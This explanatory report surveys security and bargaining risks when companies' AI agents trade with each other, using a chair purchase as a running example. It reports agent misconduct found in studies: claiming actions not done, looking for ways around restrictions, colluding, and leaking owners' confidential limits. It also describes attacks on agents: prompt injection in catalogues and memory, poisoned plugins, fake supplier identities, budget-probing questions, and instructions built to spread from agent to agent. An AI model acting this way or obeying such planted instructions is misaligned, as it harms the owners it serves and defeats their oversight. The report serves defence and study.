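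Some attacks also outlast the conversation. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a supplier can try to get its own claims into them. For example, it might send a message saying that the agent's owner was delighted with its last order. If the agent records this as its own experience, it might favour that supplier months later. Mao and colleagues point out that this is harder to detect than ordinary injection because the agent's behaviour changes gradually. They recommend recording the source of every note, rejecting notes from untrusted sources and making old notes expire. An agent that passes messages to other agents can also spread injected instructions to them.

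### False identities

A counterparty chooses its own name, which credentials it displays and how many accounts it opens. The firm's agent may wrongly assume that a familiar name belongs to the company it knows, or that accounts with different names belong to different companies.

In the simplest attack, which predates AI agents, someone poses as a supplier the firm already uses and sends new bank details shortly before a payment is due. An employee might phone the supplier to check, using a number from an earlier invoice, but an agent that handles the whole exchange by message may have no second channel. A bank transfer to the wrong account could cost the firm the full $5,920. A signature helps only if the agent knows in advance which key belongs to the real supplier. Mao and colleagues note that the signatures and account credentials agents use today don't convey what an agent is authorised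 to do or which policies it follows.

A seller can commit a less obvious fraud by using multiple identities. Suppose the going price for a chair is $130, and one company poses as five suppliers. Four quote about $165, and the fifth quotes $142. A buyer's agent compares all five, takes the $142 quote as a bargain and overpays by $480 on 40 chairs. The agent compares the quotes correctly, but it treats them as independent evidence of the market price when they all come from one company.

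A company can have its accounts buy from and review each other until they have a good record, so reputation systems are weakest against patient attackers. Unsupported claims of status can also sway some agents. In the Magentic Marketplace tests, invented credentials and reviews led GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send more payments to the businesses that used them.

### Poisoned tools

The supplier might invite the firm's agent to use a tool, such as a calculator for delivery costs or a plugin that fills in the order form. The supplier then controls the tool's description, its results and possibly its code. The agent relies on the tool to do what the description says. The agent also reads the description before deciding whether to use the tool, so an injection in the description can reach the agent even if it never runs the tool.

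Mao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a bad tool causes a bad payment. In the first, the tool gives the agent false data. For example, a comparison tool might report that every other supplier is out of stock, leading the agent to order at a high price even though its reasoning is sound. The firm can defend itself by checking important facts with a second, unrelated source.

In the second case, the plugin changes the order after the agent approves it. For example, the agent approves 40 chairs at $142, and the plugin submits 40 at $149. Checking a second source doesn't help, because the agent's information and decision were sound. The firm needs software outside the plugin that compares the final order with the approved one before any money moves. Some payment protocols support a version of this check by tying a payment to a digest, a short code calculated from the exact contents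 of the request. If anyone alters the request, the code no longer matches.

If an installed plugin remains connected after the chair purchase, it may read or alter the firm's orders with other suppliers, so the firm risks far more than the price of the chairs. An attacker can also gain the same access without dealing with the firm, by tampering with a software component that the agent's vendor uses.

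### Questions that reveal the budget

A supplier can profit from what the agent knows without making the agent do anything forbidden. The supplier chooses its questions and offers, and the agent may answer as though the supplier were helping the owner. Suppose the supplier would sell the 40 chairs for $135 each plus $240 for delivery, a total of $5,640. If it learns that the firm's limit is $6,000, it can hold out for $144 a chair, which brings the total with delivery to exactly $6,000. Revealing the limit then costs the firm $360, even though the agent stayed within it.

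A supplier can work out the agent's price limit even if the agent never states it. If the supplier knows that the limit lies between $120 and $160, it can propose $140 and see whether the agent would accept. Each honest answer halves the range, so after five answers the supplier knows the limit to within $1.25. A cautious agent might refuse to discuss hypothetical prices, but it can't bargain without revealing something about its limit. A supplier with several accounts can spread its questions across them so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

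One remedy is to keep the limit from the negotiating agent. The owner can give the agent a target price and have separate software check the total. This works only if the software doesn't report every refusal to the supplier, since an acceptance at $5,990 and a refusal at $6,010 would reveal the limit to within $20. The owner could instead end the negotiation or send the offer to a person after the first refusal.

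The agent might hold information that is more valuable to a counterparty than the budget, such as competing quotes, staff addresses, card details or plans for a new office. A supplier that asks for "context" to prepare a better offer could receive all of it. Agents also disclose such information by accident, but an attacker can choose questions that make disclosure more likely.

### Twelve paths from weakness to loss

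In most of these attacks, the weakness and the loss are in different parts of the system. A hidden line affects the language model, but the loss appears in the payment account, where the bank sees a properly authorised charge. Mao and colleagues organise their survey around this pattern. They divide a trading agent and its surroundings into layers, including reasoning, tools, identity, settlement (the completion of a payment) and legal compliance. For each ordered pair of layers, they ask whether a failure in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's own defences. They identify 12 such attack paths.

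| Path | Layers crossed | How the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Language model to blockchain | Injected text triggers a signed payment |
| Prompt to key | Language model to custody of keys | Injected text gets past the protection around a signing key |
| Tool to reasoning | Tool to reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision |
| Tool to transaction | Tool to blockchain | A tool alters a payment after a correct decision |
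| Supply to integrity | Software supply chain to all layers | A plugin with a hidden backdoor alters transactions |
| Agent to market | Messages between agents to market | A counterparty exploits a model's biases in negotiation |
| Identity to market | Reputation to market | Fake identities earn trust, then manipulate a market together |
| Collusion to escrow | Several agents to settlement | Colluding evaluators release money held in escrow |
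| Oracle to position | Data feed to portfolio | Small errors in a price feed build up into a large loss |
| Negotiation to compliance | Protocol to compliance | Agents split payments to stay below reporting thresholds |
| Model to authorisation | Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check |
| Regulation to integrity | Compliance to market | A gap in regulation allows money laundering |

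The survey draws on 142 works, including academic papers, protocol documents and incident reports. It identifies the prompt-to-transaction path, the two tool paths and the supply-to-integrity path as the most immediate risks, because each turns public text or outside software into an authorised payment. It describes the evidence for the model and regulation paths, and for collusion over escrow, as more speculative. Two people independently assigned layers to a sample of the material and agreed closely wherever both gave an answer, which makes the categories usable. The survey doesn't measure how often any of the attacks occurs.

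Much of the survey concerns blockchain payments, which, unlike card payments, nobody can reverse. Otherwise, a hidden instruction leads to an authorised charge in the same way for both.

### What an owner can do alone

No model reliably resists every prompt injection, and AP2, a protocol for agent payments, is designed on the assumption that none will. The owner can still limit what a successful attack does, most thoroughly by separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts.

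CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two language models. The first receives only the owner's request and writes a short program, for example to collect three quotes, pick the cheapest that meets the specification and place an order. The second reads the suppliers' pages but has no tools and can only return values such as a price or a delivery date. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the owner's rules before every action. A rule might allow payments only to accounts on the firm's own list, whatever instructions a web page contains.

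A hidden instruction on a specification sheet can still corrupt what the second model reports about that sheet. It can't add a step to the program, such as emailing the firm's files to the supplier, because the model that writes the program never reads the sheet. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protection therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. AgentDojo mostly covers office work such as handling email, travel and bank payments, and Mao and colleagues note that it omits the finance-specific attacks they describe. The reduction could be larger in a negotiation, where the next step depends on what the other side has just written. The firm could reduce each reply to a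 form with fields for price, quantity and delivery date, but it would then miss an offer that fits none of the fields, such as a free trial of two chairs.

Separation also doesn't protect against false information. If the supplier falsely states on its page that the armrests are adjustable, the second model will repeat the claim and the program will order the wrong chairs.

Defences that add less overhead give weaker protection. Mao and colleagues compare several and describe the overhead of each in words. Filtering suspicious text before the model reads it adds little overhead, but it mainly stops direct attacks and can remove legitimate content. Training or configuring a model to rank its owner's instructions above outside text adds more overhead and stops more attacks. They rate checking each proposed action against a policy as the most robust single defence, but its overhead is high because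 of the delay it adds. Having several models check every decision adds even more overhead, and it fails if the models all share the same weakness.

Tool restrictions are simple by comparison. An agent that buys chairs needs to read product pages, exchange messages with suppliers and submit an order. It doesn't need access to the firm's whole mailbox or permission to install software or add new payees. Each permission the owner removes is one an attacker can't use, whichever route the attack takes. But the restrictions will sometimes keep the agent from finishing a legitimate task, for example when a good supplier accepts orders only through its own plugin, which the agent can't install.

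The owner can also isolate each counterparty's data. The firm would start a separate session for each supplier and carry over only a few checked fields. One supplier's hidden text then can't affect how the agent treats another, and no supplier can extract a competitor's quote, because its session doesn't contain one. The firm loses some bargaining power, because its agent can no longer tell one supplier that another has offered $138 unless the owner decides to release that figure.

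Spending caps limit the damage when all other defenses fail. The payment software must cap total spending as well as each order. If the only limit were $6,000 per order, a hijacked agent could place ten orders of $5,900 and spend $59,000.

An attacker can evade an approval threshold that applies to each order separately. If a firm requires a person to approve any order above $500, the attacker can split a large purchase into orders of $490, and each one goes through. If the firm also caps unapproved spending at $2,000 a month, the attacker can take no more than that without a person's approval, however it divides the orders. Having a person approve every order would be safer, but at three minutes each, 100 purchases a month would take five hours.

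A person's approval is a useful check only if the approval screen describes the order accurately. If a compromised agent writes the summary on that screen, it can describe a premium model as the standard one. The screen should therefore show the item code, total, payee and delivery terms taken directly from the order. Even then, someone who has approved many ordinary purchases may not read the next one carefully.

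### Why these controls do little for anyone else

A spending cap limits only what an agent pays, so a hijacked agent can still harm other firms. Suppose an attacker has the firm's agent reserve 40 chairs at each of 20 suppliers without paying. No cap or approval threshold applies because the firm has spent nothing, but the suppliers can't sell those 800 chairs to other customers. The agent could also send its suppliers messages with hidden instructions. To limit this harm, the firm would have to restrict the agent's messages and reservations as well as its payments, but it has less reason to do so because the losses fall on others.

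Isolation is a partial exception. Keeping each supplier's data separate protects both the firm's bargaining position and the suppliers, whose confidential quotes might otherwise reach competitors. But a supplier can't see whether the firm does this, so it has to trust the firm or withhold the information.

Caps don't limit the attacker's total income either. If a fraudulent supplier takes $2,000 from each of 1,000 firms, the attacker gets $2 million while every firm stays within its limit. A firm with strong protection may divert the attacker to one with less. Reid and colleagues conclude that as agents move from a single organisation into shared and open environments, the organisation deploying them is less and less able to apply the controls they need. The chair firm can block a supplier after finding hidden instructions in its catalogue, but the catalogue stays online for the next buyer's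 agent to read.

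## What goes wrong when neither side is attacking?

The chair firm can lose money even when the supplier is honest and nobody has planted instructions for the firm's agent to read. The two agents may record different prices, or the firm's agent may reveal its spending limit when the supplier's agent asks about the budget. A filter for hostile text won't catch either problem, since every message comes from a genuine company doing ordinary business.

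### 488 scenarios with separate owners

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the software company Salesforce, covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents with different owners had to complete a task that none could finish alone. Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment with private documents, tools and passwords. The agents could find each other in a directory and exchange messages but couldn't open each other's files. They ran in three commercial harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) with 2026 models such as Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

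The runs covered 488 scenarios. In 374 of them the agents shared a goal, such as assembling a legal memo from documents that several of them held. In 56 their interests partly diverged. In the other 58 they were opponents, for example in a contract negotiation, so only about one scenario in eight resembles the chair purchase.

Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run on three layers. They recorded what each agent did in its container, checked whether the final result was correct, and had a language model judge each agent's behavior in its messages. For the chair purchase, the first layer would show whether the agent submitted an order, and the second whether the order was for the right chairs at under $6,000. The third would show whether the agent had told the supplier about the $6,000 limit.

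From these records they derived 20 types of failure in four categories.

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Finding and using other agents | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; contacting it only if the task names what it holds; wrongly concluding that one lacks an ability; not using a reply; changing or dropping an owner's limit when passing on work |
| Keeping facts and records consistent | Asking another agent about one's own material; filing before a reply arrives; calling a document unavailable without asking its holder; filing records that disagree; losing the link between an action and the authority for it |
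| Checking claims | Never going back to the source; treating a report of evidence as the evidence; noticing a contradiction but ignoring it; holding contradictory facts without drawing the conclusion |
| Conduct | Claiming to have done something one hasn't; disclosing private information; following a private instruction against the evidence; colluding; looking for ways around restrictions; acting on authority outside its valid period |

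The study shows which failures occur but doesn't measure how often they do. Software tagged most of the runs, and people checked as much of the tagging as they could, so some failures may have gone unnoticed. The team ran each model in a harness that suits it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models, so they can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's. Some scenarios included scripted deception, such as an agent with orders to hide a fact, so some failures involved a dishonest party.

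### No agent went back to the source

No agent in any of the runs re-fetched a document or re-queried a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation or compared a claim with information they already had. In one run, every agent could search the web, and the coordinating agent received quotations that two other agents had found on news sites. It filed the answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. The quotations were accurate, but the coordinator would also have filed invented ones.

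No agent rechecked a claim in 2,500 runs, which by the 3/n rule would normally mean that agents recheck claims less than about 0.12% of the time. That estimate assumes that the runs were independent and that every agent had a claim to test and the means to test it, but some agents had no access to the source. The coordinator, however, could have checked the news sites in seconds.

Honest mistakes can spread this way. In another run, only one agent could reach the web. After its built-in search tool refused two requests, the agent told the others it had no access, and the team failed the task. An agent in the same position in a different run tried a command-line request instead and found the answer. The supplier's agent could make a similar mistake by relying on an outdated count and reporting 40 chairs in stock. The firm's agent would probably accept the number, and the firm would learn of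 the shortage on delivery day.

Noticing a contradiction didn't always help either. A shopper's agent wanted eight tents, but the merchant's agent said only two were left and the rest would take 18 days. The shopper's agent objected that a public shipping board showed the same tents leaving the warehouse sooner. When the merchant's agent refused to explain, the shopper's agent gave up and reported that no purchase was possible. The merchant's agent was concealing that it had 40 tents, but an agent relying on a faulty stock system could have sent the same messages.

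Agents did test claims when the procedure required it, for example when a software release had to pass a numerical test first.

### What agents give away by accident

In the competitive scenarios, buyers' agents routinely told sellers about their owners' private spending policies, whichever channel carried the messages. Sellers' agents also disclosed private information. In one negotiation over a commercial lease, the seller had told its agent not to reveal its minimum price of $350,000. After the two sides agreed, the agent confirmed the deal by pasting in its entire record, including that figure. This was too late to affect the price of that lease, but the buyer would know the seller's limit in any later negotiation.

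An agent can disclose confidential information and still reach a settlement that looks good. In a dispute over an unreliable online service, the client wanted credits for several failures. The vendor's agent refused to pay for one of them and explained that the vendor's internal review had attributed the failure to the client's own traffic, although the agent's instructions made that finding confidential. Both sides then filed the same settlement of $24,000. It passed all ten outcome checks, which covered matters such as whether the amounts agreed and whether the vendor had authority to offer them, but did not cover confidentiality.

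The model that judged conduct gave the vendor's agent a disclosure score of 4 out of 10. A higher score probably means a more serious disclosure, because the agent that revealed the $350,000 limit scored 9. But a vendor that looked only at the settlement would have concluded that its agent had done its job.

Agents are more likely to make such disclosures when they negotiate, because a private fact is often the most persuasive reason they can give. They also tend to send whole files when the other side needs only one line. If the supplier asks the chair firm's agent where to deliver, the agent might attach the purchase request, which contains the address and the $6,000 limit.

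Filters that catch private numbers in an agent's messages are hard to build. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype from an industry association for business software, in which a retailer's agent bought 100 tents from other companies' agents. The developers searched its outgoing messages for private figures and found one written as "9.168k", which a search for "9,168" would miss. They therefore compared numerical values instead of text, but this would still miss a figure that the recipient can calculate. If a supplier quotes $5,920 and the buyer's agent replies that this leaves $80 in the budget, the supplier can work out that the limit is $6,000.

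The firm can't take such a message back. As Reid and colleagues note, it also can't control what the recipient's agent does with the information, which is worse when the information is about the firm's customers and comes with conditions on its use.

### Two records of one deal

The protocols that carry agents' messages don't check that both sides record the same deal. While discussing the $240 delivery charge, the chair firm's agent might take a friendly remark to mean that the supplier has waived it. The firm then records a total of $5,680, and the supplier records $5,920. Both agents report success, and nobody notices the difference until the invoice arrives.

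Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a fact could come up in the conversation and still not reach the right field in either side's record. In one security scenario, an agent identified the compromised computer correctly in its written account but named a different one in the official field. Software that reads that field would act on the wrong computer.

Timing can also cause a mismatch. Lead agents often filed their results before every other agent had replied, and they did so more often as the number of agents grew. For example, the firm's agent might place the order while the supplier's stock agent is still checking whether the chairs have adjustable armrests. The answer then changes the supplier's record but not the firm's.

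One buyer's agent avoided these problems with a single extra message. Before filing a contract for cloud computing, it sent the seller's agent the terms exactly as it planned to record them, including a 12-month term, a monthly commitment of $7,900 and a 12% discount. It asked the seller's agent to point out any differences before either of them filed, and the two records matched. The chair firm could tell its agent to do the same. This wouldn't reveal that the two companies mean different things by "delivery by Friday". They would need a shared vocabulary to catch that.

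### Limits that change during the negotiation

An agent may also agree to a deal that its owner no longer permits. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent's software read the limit only once, when the negotiation began, so the agent closes a deal above $10,000 without any misjudgement by the model. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

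Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The remedy is for the agent to read the limit again immediately before it commits, when the price is final. A manager could still change the limit between that check and the commitment, but this is much less likely in a few seconds than over several days.

A spending cap in the payment software only partly solves the problem, because it applies when the company pays, and by then the agent may already have promised to buy. If the chair firm cuts its limit from $6,000 to $5,000 and its agent still agrees to pay $5,920, the cap will block the payment, but the supplier may already have set aside the chairs and booked a carrier.

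Limits can also change when one agent passes work to another. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents dropped, narrowed or broadened price ceilings, caps on renewal charges and requirements for approval. Suppose the firm's instruction is "up to $6,000 including delivery", but its main agent tells a negotiating agent "up to $6,000". The negotiating agent could agree to $149 a chair, or $5,960, and with delivery the firm would owe $6,200.

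### When an agent takes on the other side's role

In a long conversation, an agent can start to speak for the other party even when no one is manipulating it. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. In one, a customer's agent began to write like a hotel's agent and put together its own package. The hotel's agent didn't correct it and accepted the package.

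This role change happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal, and typically came after seven or more turns. Customers' agents did it more often than sellers' agents, which the researchers suggest may be because models' training contains more examples of speaking for a business. Models that reasoned before replying did it 32.8% of the time on average, only slightly less than the 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Stronger instructions about whose interests to represent reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Requiring structured responses at particular points cut the rate to 9%.

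These were 2025 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 already did better than most of the others. A language model identified the role changes and agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations, so the lowest rates could be mostly its errors. An agent can also sound like the other side without accepting a worse deal. But an owner couldn't detect the problem by counting completed purchases, because 93% of the conversations ended in a transaction.

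An agent can keep its role and still give in too easily. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weighting of the terms. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The main tests used the model Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

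The researchers scored each agent's result from 0, where it would do as well by walking away, to 1, its best possible deal. With no extra information, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. Given the reported standard errors, chance could explain the seller's fall, but it is a less likely explanation for the buyer's gain. There is no sign that the extra information helped the seller, though it should have.

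Judging by their written reasoning, the agents generally understood what the other side wanted, but sellers made concessions without asking for enough in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior finish got roughly the same price as sellers who kept it, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Final prices tracked the first price mentioned much more closely than they tracked how much either side cared about price. If the chair firm's agent behaves the same way, a negotiation that starts from the supplier's $160 could end higher than one that starts from the firm's own offer of $125.

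Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this requirement raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Improving the format of offers therefore won't necessarily make agents negotiate better.

In this experiment the sellers gave in more, but in the hotel, car and supply conversations the customers' agents were more likely to lose their role. We therefore cannot conclude that either side of the market is safe.

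### Unequal bargaining ability

An early experiment measured how much money a party loses when its agent is the weaker one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronic devices, vehicles and property. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong negotiator and compared deals between two copies of it with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more. Weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, with GPT-3.5 doing worst. The comparison uses the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property largely determines the percentages. All these models are now old. For the chair firm, a 2% loss would be about $118.

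Some of the buyers also went over budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1. None did so when the budget was at or above the retail price. The chair firm's limit is $400 below the supplier's list price, a situation in which these agents sometimes overspent.

Generous budgets caused a different problem. Sellers' agents often asked about the budget early, as human salespeople do, and many buyers' agents answered despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and buyers accepted. Across all models, buyers with the smallest budgets got discounts almost nine percentage points larger than those with the biggest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with a very small budget can only make a deal at a large discount. But agents with bigger budgets also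 tended to accept any offer they could afford.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated for a week in an office marketplace without asking them to approve anything. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees carried out the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents made in one of the Opus-only markets.

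Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are noticeable because the median price was $12. The same owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Although models were assigned at random, agents did not make deals at random, so the estimates overstate how much better Opus agents bargained if they also picked better opportunities.

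The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey was too small to show that nobody could tell the difference, and a couple of dollars is easy to overlook. A firm that makes hundreds of purchases would lose more in total, but it would find any single purchase just as hard to judge.

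Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on what it paid, or on what it earned once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so this may not hold in a tougher market. The result still suggests that an owner can't compensate for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard.

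### Is a poor bargain a security failure?

Suppose the supplier would have accepted $135 a chair, but the firm's agent agrees to $142. The firm pays $280 more than it had to. This isn't a security failure, because the agent stayed within the limit, revealed nothing private and recorded the same terms as the supplier. A security failure occurs when an agent exceeds its authority or discloses something it should protect, or when someone gains control they shouldn't have. If the firm's agent had revealed the $6,000 limit and the supplier had raised its price in response, the disclosure would be a security failure that led to a higher price.

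There are good reasons not to count the $280 as harm. The supplier gained what the firm lost, and a better agent for the firm would only shift that loss to the supplier. Nobody has a right to the lowest price the other side would accept, and the firm is still better off than if it had bought nothing. If every price above the minimum counted as harm, almost every sale would be a security incident, and serious incidents would be harder to find.

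This argument is weaker when one side's loss isn't the other's gain. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that in 73 of 175 valid agreements, both sides filed matching contracts but missed terms that would have increased their combined gain. For example, delivery a week later might save the supplier $150 and cost the firm only $20. If they agreed to the later date and took $80 off the price, the firm would be $60 better off and the supplier $70. If their agents overlook this option, neither side gets any of that $130.

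Bargaining losses can also become systematic. A person who regularly overpays may notice and change their approach, but the employees in Anthropic's experiment gave little sign of noticing. People who can afford only weaker agents would tend to lose repeatedly to companies with stronger ones. If a supplier discovers that a popular agent settles close to the opening price, it can open higher with everyone who uses that agent. The weakness then works much like a security vulnerability, even though the supplier is only bargaining, without lying or sending hidden instructions.

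It makes sense to treat an ordinary poor bargain as a commercial loss, and a predictable weakness that other parties can exploit as a security problem. An owner who sees only one deal can't tell the two apart. In the MACH Alliance prototype, the retailer's agent could pay up to $94 per tent. With no competing supplier, it paid $91.88 on average and the full $94 in three of 20 runs. Each of those purchases complied with the retailer's policy, and the developers saw the pattern only because they repeated the negotiation. After they added competing suppliers, the standard run still settled at $91.68, although one supplier could have accepted as little as $86.

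## How does harm reach people outside the deal?

The chair firm and its supplier can both be happy with an order that harms somebody else. The firm's agent may repeat a hidden instruction from the supplier's catalogue in its messages and mislead a carrier's agent. If the supplier and its competitors all use pricing software, chairs may stay expensive for every office in town. The firm's agent may also look for a delivery date in a system that the firm has no right to use. The people harmed can't protect themselves by choosing their trading partners carefully, because they had no say in these dealings.

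### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An ordinary prompt injection affects the agent that reads it. Some also contain an instruction to pass them on to other agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this early on in a simulated town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The researchers replaced one agent's instructions and watched the new ones spread. In a town of ten, the new instructions reached every agent after 4.7 rounds, and doubling the population raised this only to 6.3. But they died out if the agents' memory system gave them no special weight. The models are now old, so the experiment mainly shows that this kind of spread is possible.

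An instruction keeps spreading if each agent that carries it produces more than one new carrier on average. This average is the number of agents a carrier contacts multiplied by the chance that a contact becomes a carrier. Suppose an instruction gets into 100 purchasing agents that each contact 20 others. If the chance is 4%, each carrier produces 0.8 new ones. The first 100 lead to 80 more, then 64, then 51, and the spread dies out after reaching about 500 agents. If the chance is 6%, each carrier produces 1.2 new ones, and more than 3,000 agents have carried the instruction after ten rounds. An owner watching a single agent would hardly notice the difference between 4% and 6%.

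The calculation assumes that every contact is new and that the chance stays the same, which is unlikely to hold for long. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ideas survive when agents pass them on in their own words. The researchers used one model to rewrite messages repeatedly, kept the versions that spread best, and released them among teams of six coding agents and along chains of agents that met only briefly. In the teams, few messages spread if the first carrier could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Many messages changed as they passed along the chains. For example, one about American dominance ended up about the type of computer the agents ran on.

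Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted a message that called for AI systems to dominate people, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. An attacker who knew about the warning could still look for messages that get past it.

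Other tests also found that an instruction can fail at several points. *AgentWorm* (2026) followed malicious instructions through as many as five transfers between agents. One version had a 74% chance of success at each transfer, and its chains averaged three transfers. The model Kimi-K2.5 often saved the malicious instructions but refused to carry out the resulting commands after a restart. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner tried several ways to get one agent to broadcast a message that would recruit other agents. The agent refused every time, but there were only a handful of attempts.

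### 506 attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours in late January 2026 and found that 506 of them (2.6%) contained instructions for any AI agent that read them. The report counts these attempts but not the agents that obeyed, and describes only what an agent could do if it processed such a post carelessly. Its conclusion calls the manipulation techniques effective, but a count of attempts can't establish that.

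A single account had posted 59 duplicates, about 12% of the total. Those posts asked readers to upvote them and to follow certain accounts. Upvotes can make a post more visible, so an agent that obeys may expose others to the instruction without repeating it. A forum post also reaches far more agents than a private conversation does. If 10,000 agents read a post, an instruction that works on only one in 1,000 still works on ten of them.

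In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where the two researchers work, Riegler said that the most prolific manipulators were agents that people had instructed to behave that way. Moltbook is therefore better evidence that people will use agents to attack other agents than that agents will start doing so unprompted.

A later study, *When Agents Talk* (2026), covered 228,684 Moltbook posts over 17 days and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much broader than posts with embedded instructions, so the two percentages don't show that attacks became more common.

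### Tools that many agents share

A compromised tool can affect agents that never exchange messages with one another. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical volunteer-run server that supplies market data to many companies' agents. An attacker tampers with an update so that the server still returns the right data but attaches hidden instructions. Some agents obey the instructions. Others summarise the response for a partner company's agent and include the instructions in the summary. Within hours, the instructions are affecting agents in dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another.

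The security group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake "skills", or add-ons for agents, that had appeared on the public registry ClawHub within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers, and one reached the registry's front page, according to Fortune (2026). This shows that a registry can distribute malicious tools widely, but people had to install the fake skills, which did not spread from agent to agent.

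Mistakes can spread through a registry too. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the share of Model Context Protocol servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. These servers offer tools that agents can use. If a coding agent writes a delivery calculator that leaves out a surcharge, every purchasing agent that uses it will underestimate delivery costs. The purchasing agents' owners may not know that they share this fault, even if they tested their own software thoroughly.

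### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' software can harm buyers even if the sellers never communicate. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high by watching and responding to each other, without an agreement. Under competition law, high prices are generally an offence only if there was an agreement.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer a product that costs 1.00 to make. If each seller sets the most profitable price given what the others charge, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.08 a round. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond and everyone's profit falls to 0.08, that seller earns 0.12 less in each later round than if it had kept its price at 2.05, so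 two such rounds more than cancel the gain. Software makes undercutting less attractive because it can detect a price cut and match it almost at once.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone would also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

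The estimates differ between versions of the research. In a shorter article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), reported that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when every station had adopted the software than when none had. The older figures of 9%, and 28% for markets with two stations, come from a 2020 working paper by Assad. The price drivers pay rises by a much smaller percentage than the margin, which is only the gap between price and cost. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3%, to the price.

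The researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software. They inferred adoption when at least two aspects of a station's pricing changed abruptly within four weeks, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors. About a fifth of stations met this test. A station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its profits, so the researchers estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it. In markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

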